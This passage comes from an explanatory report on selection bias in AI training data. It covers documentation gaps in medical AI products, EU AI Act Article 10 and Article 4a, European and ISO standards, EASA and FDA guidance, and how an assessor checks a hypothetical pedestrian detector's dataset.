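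| *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Reporting* | Training data of 22 eye-disease models | 7 of 22 | 5 of 22 |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because some reviews examined regulators' documents and others journal articles, and only the last row concerns training data alone. Selection causes much of its harm through the training data, which seem to be poorly described. The review in that row covered 27 models and found no information on the training data of five. The other 22 all had a stated source and size for their training data, but few had any description of the patients.

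Kikuchi and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 Japanese products gave only the number of cases, with no description of the patients. Some tests were also very small, including one with 36 cases and another with 50 images.

Reporting has improved somewhat in the United States. Almarie and colleagues compare their 15.5% for race or ethnicity with 3.6% in an earlier review of 692 devices authorised from 1995 to 2023. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found similarly low reporting for past devices, with 95.5% not reporting the demographic characteristics of the study population and 91.3% reporting no assessment of bias. The public summaries may omit information that manufacturers gave the FDA, as the paper notes, but hospitals and patients have only the summaries.

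Fewer tests report performance by group than report the number of patients in each group. Of the 545 tests that Walston and colleagues reviewed, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 gave both the numbers and the product's performance for at least one such grouping. Neither newer tests nor tests sponsored by the manufacturer were significantly more likely to include performance by group.

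A reader who has only the counts can still calculate the worst case. If a group makes up a share x of the test and the overall detection rate is D, the lowest possible detection rate for the group is

1 − (1 − D)/x

Walston and colleagues apply this to a chest X-ray product that found 84% of cases on average, in tests where 47% of the patients were women. Its detection rate for women could be as low as 1 − 0.16/0.47 = 66%. Strictly, x should be the share of women among patients who have the disease, which may differ from 47%. With an overall miss rate of 2.9% and a night share of 5%, the pedestrian detector could miss up to 58% of pedestrians at night. A buyer who knew those two numbers would have good reason to ask for a separate night test.

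Even complete demographic tables would not show whether the selection was sound. A hospital could report the age, sex and ethnicity of every patient in a dataset without mentioning that it had excluded everyone who missed the follow-up visit. Describing such exclusions is probably a harder standard to meet than reporting demographics, and these studies did not count how many documents do so.

Public datasets also have documentation problems. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which found that more than 75% of the COVID-19 datasets most often reused for AI had major shortfalls in their documentation.

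### Whether documentation becomes a formality

Developers may fill in such forms after the important decisions have been made, copy old answers and change nothing. To guard against this, Gebru and colleagues worded their questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They advise dataset creators to read the questions before collecting any data, and they oppose automatic completion because it would remove the chance to reflect. Alderman and colleagues say their recommendations are meant to prompt inquiry, not to serve as a checklist.

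There is little evidence that documentation improves datasets or models. *Data Cards* offers two case studies and describes its evidence as qualitative and anecdotal. The STANDING Together process established what 194 voting participants and many other contributors considered important, but it did not measure whether following the recommendations makes a model safer. The FDA figures show that manufacturers can start to disclose more, but not that their devices improved. In eye research, more than 90% of the studies in the *Multi-Year Analysis* did not discuss the limits of their reporting on sex or gender.

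The better argument for documentation is that some facts about selection exist nowhere else. For example, no test on the remaining images can reveal how many night pedestrians a filter deleted, but a record of the counts before and after filtering can. A useful record contains numbers that a reader can recalculate and that could have changed the decision, such as "3,000 night pedestrians recorded, 2,000 kept", rather than a general claim that "the data are diverse and representative".

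### A record for the pedestrian detector

With the numbers from the earlier examples, a short record for the first dataset could read as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Emergency braking as a backup for an attentive driver, up to 80 km/h |
| Target population | 30% of pedestrians at night, a third of them on unlit roads; estimated from traffic counts and a travel survey |
| Source | Test cars, driven mostly in working hours |
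| Filters (day / night pedestrians) | Recorded: 42,000 / 3,000. After deletion of dark and blurred images: 39,900 / 2,250. After labelling: 38,000 / 2,000 |
| Known gaps | 15 pedestrians on rainy nights; none in fog at dusk or at night; no label for wheelchair users |
| Tests | Random split: 2.9% missed. Day: 2%. Night: 20%. Sample of 300 discarded night pedestrians: 60% |
| Estimated miss rate in use | 33% at night, including discarded cases; 11.4% overall |
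| Decision | Record about 14,300 more night pedestrians, which raises the night share to 30%, and stop deleting dark images. Until then, keep the braking active at night as a backup, state the night miss rate in the manual and forbid self-driving after dark |
| Monitoring | Each month, label a random sample of night footage, including images without a detection |
| Residual risk | One night pedestrian in three missed until a new version passes; miss rates in rain and fog at night unknown |
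| Accepted by | Name, date and dataset version |

A reader who doubts the 30% figure can redo the calculation. If 40% of pedestrians were out at night, the overall miss rate would be 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 33.3% = 14.5%.

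## What regulators and certifiers require

Developers who have documented a bias and accepted the remaining risk may still need approval from a regulator or a certification company. The broadest rules are in the European Union's AI Act. It sets general requirements for training and test data and leaves the methods to technical standards, most of which are unfinished. Aviation, road vehicles and medical devices also have their own rules.

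### Article 10 of the AI Act

The main duties in the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or an AI safety component in a medical device. Article 10 covers their data. James Davenport, who leads the working group drafting the matching standards, reproduces most of the article's wording in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025).

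Article 10(2) of the EU AI Act lists what developers' data management must cover, including where the data came from, how developers cleaned the data, and what they assume the data represent. Under point (f), developers must examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Point (g) requires measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. Point (h) requires developers to identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance with the Act, and ways to close them.

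Because point (f) mentions health and safety, it covers a shortage of images from one type of scanner as well as a shortage of patients from one ethnic group. It also singles out cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", such as when a bank retrains its credit model only on applicants whom the model accepted.

Article 10(3) of the EU AI Act requires datasets to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". These requirements depend on the system's intended purpose, so developers who have not written down a target population cannot show that they comply. The words "to the best extent possible" seem to qualify only errors and completeness. If so, developers could not excuse an unrepresentative dataset by showing that better data were too expensive, although "sufficiently" gives them some leeway.

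Several datasets together can meet the requirement. A company with X-rays from a clinic for young adults could add a collection from a geriatric hospital. But pooling can create a shortcut, as it did with the images from the two skin clinics, so the company would still have to examine the combined data for bias.

Article 10(4) also requires datasets to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. Developers of a sepsis model trained on data from three American healthcare systems would have to explain why those data suit a hospital in Portugal, where doctors may order blood tests at different times.

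### Sensitive data for finding bias

To check whether a model works equally well for different groups, developers need to know who belongs to each group. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing *special categories* of personal data, such as ethnic origin and health. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026; Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) amended the AI Act in July 2026. Its preamble describes bias detection and correction as a substantial public interest, which is one of the grounds for exceptions to that prohibition.

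The amended Act has a new Article 4a, which replaces Article 10(5). The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers, the companies that put high-risk systems on the market, may process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
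- Technical limits prevent other uses of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

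The old rule applied only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends the permission, under the same conditions, to *deployers* (the organisations that use a system) and to providers of other AI systems and models. A hospital could rely on it to test a purchased model separately on patients of different ethnic origins, though the article does not require this. Article 4a is in a part of the Act that already applies, so providers can use the permission before Article 10 becomes binding.

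The conditions protect the people in the data, but they make results harder to verify. Once the provider has deleted the data, nobody can repeat the analysis, and the ban on access by other parties may keep an outside assessor from ever seeing the individual records. Providers should therefore keep the number of cases and errors for each group, and the code that produced these counts. The counts do not identify anyone if the groups are large enough.

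Terms such as "strictly necessary" are also open to dispute. Davenport said in 2025 that his group was not writing a standard for the old Article 10(5), partly because it was a permission rather than a requirement, and partly because nobody knew how to standardise such terms.

### Technical documentation

Article 11 requires providers to prepare technical documentation for the authorities and for *notified bodies*, the organisations that assess products before they go on sale. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. Providers must describe their training data, including its provenance, scope and main characteristics, and how they obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned it. They must also describe the test data, include signed and dated test reports, and give the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom they intend it to be used.

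The documentation required by Annex IV is far more informative than the public summary for general-purpose models because it explicitly covers how data is selected and cleaned. But Annex IV does not explicitly require providers to report how many cases they removed at each step. A provider could write "we deleted blurred images" without revealing that the filter removed a quarter of the night scenes.

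Smaller companies may give the information on a simplified form, which the Commission must design and notified bodies must accept. The amended Act extends this option to *small mid-cap enterprises*, companies too large to count as small or medium-sized businesses. The form's questions about selection will matter because a small company's model can injure as many people as a large one's.

### Dates and products

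The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 10 now applies from two dates:

| Date | Systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk because of their use (Annex III) | Recruitment, credit scoring, exam grading, some police and court tools |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products (Annex I) | Medical devices, lifts |

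Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic could therefore buy a diagnostic model in early 2028 and use it for years without the model having to meet Article 10.

Medical devices are in Section A of Annex I, so Article 10 applies to them directly. The Commission may limit individual requirements if the product's own legislation gives equivalent or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. For high-risk systems in Section B products, only a few provisions of the Act apply under Article 2(2), and Article 10 is not one of them.

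Section B includes cars, lorries and their trailers, motorcycles, tractors, railways and marine equipment. Its entry for the EU's main aviation safety law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, covers only unmanned aircraft and their engines, propellers, parts and remote-control equipment, so Article 10 does not apply directly to crewed aircraft either.

The requirements can still affect these products indirectly. When the Commission writes new rules for AI safety components in vehicles or aircraft, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The 2026 amendments added this instruction to seven more articles of the aviation law. They also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but required the Commission to write equivalent health and safety requirements for AI in machines, to apply by 2 August 2028.

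The pedestrian detector is part of a car, so its engineers do not have to comply with Article 10. They also cannot rely on Article 4a, going by the wording of Article 2(2). They would probably need another legal basis to label wheelchair users in footage of identifiable people, because a wheelchair can reveal information about health. Age is not a special category of personal data, so counting missed children would not raise this problem.

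Before selling the car, the manufacturer needs *type approval*, an official confirmation that the car model meets the vehicle rules. These rules can also have gaps. UN Regulation No 152, on automatic emergency braking, originally specified bright ambient light for its pedestrian tests. A detector trained almost entirely on daytime images could do well in those tests.

### The European standards

Products that meet a *harmonised standard*, a type of European standard, are presumed to comply with the law once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. Companies may show compliance in other ways, but they must then convince the authorities that their method is adequate. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21.

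The draft standard on bias is prEN 18283. According to *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), a project page of the German standards institute DIN, it covers the assessment and treatment of bias from data and from design choices in the algorithm. This includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". What counts as bias therefore depends heavily on the specification. A company that never specified that its system should work for patients over 80 could argue that the standard doesn't cover errors on them.

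The draft on datasets, prEN 18284, is more important for showing that data are representative. According to DIN's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it covers creating and managing datasets, with metrics and methods for assessing their representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. It applies to training, validation and test data.

Both drafts are late. In June 2025, Davenport was still asking for help with the section on measures of bias. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that a three-day workshop in January 2026 had reviewed both texts. The group then aimed to send them to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry, in which national standards bodies vote and comment. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg, still listed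 both as under development in July.

DIN now lists a draft edition of the bias standard dated November 2026, so the enquiry has probably opened. CENELEC's rules set a 12-week voting period, so voting would end in early 2027. DIN listed no draft edition of the dataset standard in August 2026.

Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin of 2 December, reports that EN 18286, on quality management, is the first AI Act standard to appear in the Official Journal. Following it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. The presumption does not extend to Article 10, so a company can follow the standard and still have an unrepresentative dataset.

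EN 18286 also gives a rough idea of the timetable. Its enquiry closed at the end of January 2026, and it was cited about ten months later, even though the draft had failed its first vote. At the same pace, a bias standard whose enquiry ends in early 2027 would be cited around the end of that year, when the rules for Annex III systems begin to apply, leaving providers almost no time to adapt. The dataset standard could be cited even later.

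The delay affects some Section A products. Product law lets their manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards, but the amended Act allows this only if they also follow harmonised standards or official specifications that cover all the high-risk requirements, including Article 10. None of the cited standards covers those requirements yet.

### International documents on data and bias

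Companies that need guidance now can use ISO and IEC documents, but none of these gives a presumption of conformity with Article 10.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning. Its second part defines measures of data quality, including representativeness. CEN's drafts of three other parts went through a European enquiry from 31 January to 3 April 2025. *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-1* (2025) provides an overview and terminology, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2025) sets requirements for managing data quality, and *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2025) describes how an organisation can ensure it. A sixth part, on visualising data quality, was being voted on in February 2026.

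Two ISO/IEC documents deal with bias. The technical report TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), covers the whole life of a system, from data collection to use. The technical specification TS 12791 (2024) covers the treatment of unwanted bias in models that classify cases or predict numbers. Its table of contents lists data sources and acceptance criteria under the first phase of a project, before design begins.

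| Document | Subject | Latest known stage | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal by December 2026 | Article 17 only |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft edition dated November 2026 | Not yet |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | No draft edition listed in August 2026 | Not yet |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Data quality | Published, except possibly part 6 | No |
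| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Bias in AI systems | Published in 2021 | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Treatment of unwanted bias | Published in 2024 | No |

### Aviation, road vehicles and medical devices

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most explicit rules on comparing data with the conditions of use. They appear in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance, not law. Data-management objective DM-07 requires applicants to verify that the data meet their quality requirements, including completeness and representativeness. Under DM-08, applicants must also confirm that the operational design domain and the datasets are appropriate.

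For the pedestrian detector, DM-07 would show that 5% of the images are night scenes when the target is 30%. DM-08 could show that "night" is too broad a condition because it combines lit streets with unlit roads, which are far more dangerous. A dataset with exactly 30% night images, all from lit streets, could pass a comparison based on day and night but should fail DM-08. EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025.

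Carmakers work mainly with two ISO documents. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken, for example because a sensor or algorithm is inadequate for the situation. Engineers identify *triggering conditions*, such as a person in dark clothes on an unlit road, and test how the system responds. They also search for dangerous situations nobody has thought of, for example by driving in varied conditions, and must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The evidence concerns how the car behaves, so it reveals a biased dataset only if the tests include the situations missing from the data.

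ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, fills part of this gap. It covers AI in road vehicles and expects engineers to specify, design, verify and maintain a dataset much as they would a component. They derive the data requirements from the safety requirements and analyse how shortcomings in the data could contribute to a hazard. For the detector, a limit on missed pedestrians at night would mean that the dataset must contain a certain number and variety of night scenes.

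The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses selection most directly as a question of which patients are in the data. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers describe how they collected their data, including the criteria for including and excluding patients, and how well the data represent the intended patients. It also recommends testing on data independent of the training data and reporting results for relevant subgroups. FDA guidance is not binding, and the public summaries described earlier often lack this information.

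| Rules | Main evidence on selection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Examination for bias and gaps; data sufficiently representative for the purpose | No method or number; does not apply directly to cars or aircraft |
| EASA, DM-07 and DM-08 | Data match the operational design domain, and the domain itself is appropriate | Depends on a good estimate of real frequencies |
| ISO 21448 | Tests of known dangerous conditions and a search for unknown ones | Does not focus on how cases entered the training data |
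| ISO/PAS 8800 | Dataset requirements derived from safety requirements | Engineers must justify their own limits |
| FDA draft guidance | Source of data, exclusions, fit to intended patients, results by subgroup | Recommendations only |

Evidence that satisfies one set of rules may not satisfy another. For example, a random sample of a hospital's patients may represent the intended population well enough for an FDA reviewer, but include too few cases of rare, deadly complications for an assessor who asks about dangerous conditions.

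### How an assessor checks a claim

TÜV Austria, an inspection and certification company, has been developing an audit catalogue for machine learning with scientific partners since 2019. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer et al., 2025) describes the catalogue. The statistical part of the audit requires the developer to define the application domain precisely enough that someone can draw a random sample from it, set minimum performance requirements based on the risk, and test the system on independently sampled data.

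The paper lists common pitfalls from past audits: data leakage, inadequate definitions of the domain, neglect of biases, and a lack of controls for later changes in the data. The certifier is describing its own product, so the paper is better evidence of what goes wrong in development than of whether certified systems are safer.

An assessor of the pedestrian detector would first check how the domain is defined. "Urban and rural roads, day and night" is inadequate because nobody can draw a random sample from it without knowing how often each condition occurs. The engineers' record is better because it gives these frequencies and cites traffic counts and a travel survey as the sources, though the assessor would still ask whether the traffic counters worked in the dark.

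Next, suppose the manufacturer had set performance limits in advance of 3% missed pedestrians by day and 10% at night. If the detector misses 20 of 1,000 people by day, the true rate is below 3% with 95% confidence, and it passes the daytime limit. If it misses 60 of 300 at night, the true rate is very unlikely to be below 16%, and it fails the night limit. Together, these limits imply an overall limit of 0.70 × 3% + 0.30 × 10% = 5.1%. The detector missed only 2.9% of pedestrians in the original test set, so checking that result against the overall limit alone would have hidden the failure at night.

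The source of the test images matters as much as their number. An assessor who tests the system on 300 pedestrians filmed at night should expect 60 misses if the images come from the finished dataset, but 100 if they come from the raw recordings, which still include the dark and blurred images that were later deleted. Even the raw recordings were made mostly during working hours, so the best test would use new footage from randomly chosen times and roads.

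*Data leakage* means that information from the test data has reached the model during development. It can happen when engineers split video frames at random, which can put pictures of the same person on the same street in both the training and test sets. Suppose 40% of the night pedestrians in a test come from drives that also supplied training images, and the detector misses 5% of those pedestrians and 30% of the rest. The measured miss rate is 0.40 × 5% + 0.60 × 30% = 20%, although the rate on new drives is 30%. The assessor can check for leakage by comparing the time, place and vehicle of every recording in the two sets.

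The assessor can also test the record of the selection. According to the engineers, 2,000 of the 3,000 night pedestrians they recorded remained after filtering and labelling. If the assessor picks 150 of the 3,000 at random, about 100 should be in the final dataset. If only 75 are, which is more than four standard deviations below the expected number, an unrecorded step probably removed people. The assessor can do this check only if the engineers have kept the raw files.

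Finally, the assessor would look at the monitoring plan. The engineers intend to label a random sample of night footage every month, but they have not recorded how many pedestrians the sample should contain or what result would make them switch the system off. Without these figures, the plan would not require them to act even if the miss rate rose for months.

On this evidence, an assessor should reject a claim that the first version detects pedestrians reliably at night. A narrower claim, that it detects at least 97% of people by day, could pass if the daytime sample was random and free of leakage. The certificate would then have to state clearly that it covers only daytime use, because a buyer who sees only the word "certified" may assume that it covers night-time use too.

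### Who should decide how much bias is acceptable

A bias standard involves value judgements as well as technical decisions, such as how to calculate a confidence interval. If a company can lower the miss rate by two points for adults or by three points for children, statistics alone cannot determine which is better. Critics object to leaving such choices to private standards bodies. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of these bodies in the AI Act, groups the limits of standardisation under feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights.

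The argument about legitimacy is that a harmonised standard has legal effects, although no parliament votes on its text and outsiders can see little of how the committee wrote it. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry after the Commission told a complainant that it could not make the minutes of JTC 21 public, for reasons of data protection and copyright. In European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter to the Commission's president, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho acknowledged that the Commission's reply of February 2026 had clarified several aspects of its oversight. She still asked for more openness in November 2026, according to European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

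The faster process has also reduced the opportunities to object. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI drafts approved at the enquiry stage could skip the final formal vote. The committee would address comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. They call the measure exceptional and temporary, and point out that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. But the first edition of the bias standard, which companies would use when the law takes effect, could leave a valid objection unanswered.

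Who sits on the committee matters too. JTC 21 surveyed its participants in 2025 and received 146 responses from 195 eligible people. ETUC acknowledges in its newsletter that the results may not be representative. Non-response may have biased them, since the 49 people who did not reply might be those with the least time or money for committee work.

Supporters of the present system can answer that legislators cannot write detailed test methods for thousands of products, and that standards are voluntary. The Commission also reviews the texts before citing them. Drafts can also fail the enquiry. The quality management draft attracted 1,288 comments and failed on both voting criteria, the number of countries in favour and their share of the population.

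The main alternative is for the Commission to write *common specifications* itself, which the Act allows as a fallback. That would make a public institution responsible but would not supply the missing technical knowledge. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* describes a Commission proposal from October 2026 that would clarify when the Commission may use such specifications. It would also widen participation in standard-setting and guarantee free access to standards developed under EU law. Parliament and the Council have not yet considered the proposal.

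The draft standards may leave companies to decide how much bias is acceptable, though both sides tend to assume the standards will settle this. According to the British standards body BSI, a draft on AI risk management requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". If the bias standard does the same, the decision will fall to developers, who also pay for any extra data, rather than to legislators or committee members.

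Standards bodies are therefore most useful for setting methods of measurement, where expertise matters most. Regulators should publicly set the limits on injuries and on differences between groups, at least for products whose failures can kill people who never chose to use them. Documentation for a car's braking system, for example, doesn't give pedestrians a choice about being exposed to it.

### A number for "sufficiently representative"

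Article 10(3) contains no numerical threshold, so nobody can calculate from the law alone whether a dataset passes. A number would make the duty easier to plan for and enforce. It would also help small companies, which can less easily afford experts to argue about what "sufficiently" means. Without one, two notified bodies can reach opposite verdicts on the same data, and a company under commercial pressure can choose a lenient tolerance and defend it afterwards.

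The difficulty is that no single number measures what matters. Suppose the law required the total variation distance between dataset and target population to be at most ten percentage points. Three versions of the pedestrian dataset would fare as follows:

| Dataset | Distance | Verdict | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% night instead of 30% | 5 points | Pass | The measured average is slightly too good |
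| Correct except that it lacks the one pedestrian in 500 on an unlit road in heavy rain | 0.2 points | Pass | No evidence about a very dangerous condition |
| 50% night, with plenty of daytime images | 20 points | Fail | More examples of the harder condition |

The rule would allow the dangerous gap and forbid a sensible way to train the detector. The result also depends on how finely developers divide the conditions. With only "day" and "night", the second dataset might have a distance of almost zero, while with thousands of narrow categories even a good dataset would look unrepresentative. Developers could choose the categories that give the best result. The limits for Cramér's V suggested in the aviation study described earlier have a similar problem.

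In 1978, American agencies adopted a *four-fifths rule* for hiring, under which they generally treat a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A rate below this threshold prompts further examination but does not decide the outcome, and a procedure that passes can still be unfair. A similar rule for datasets could require an explanation whenever a condition's share of the data is less than half its real-world share.

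A numerical requirement would be better for safety if it applied to the test evidence for each dangerous condition. A regulator could set the highest acceptable miss rate for a type of product and require enough independent cases to show that the product meets it. If the limit for people on unlit roads were 1%, the manufacturer would need at least 300 such encounters without a miss, however rare they are in ordinary traffic. The detector in the example misses 40% of these people, so it would probably miss someone within the first ten encounters.
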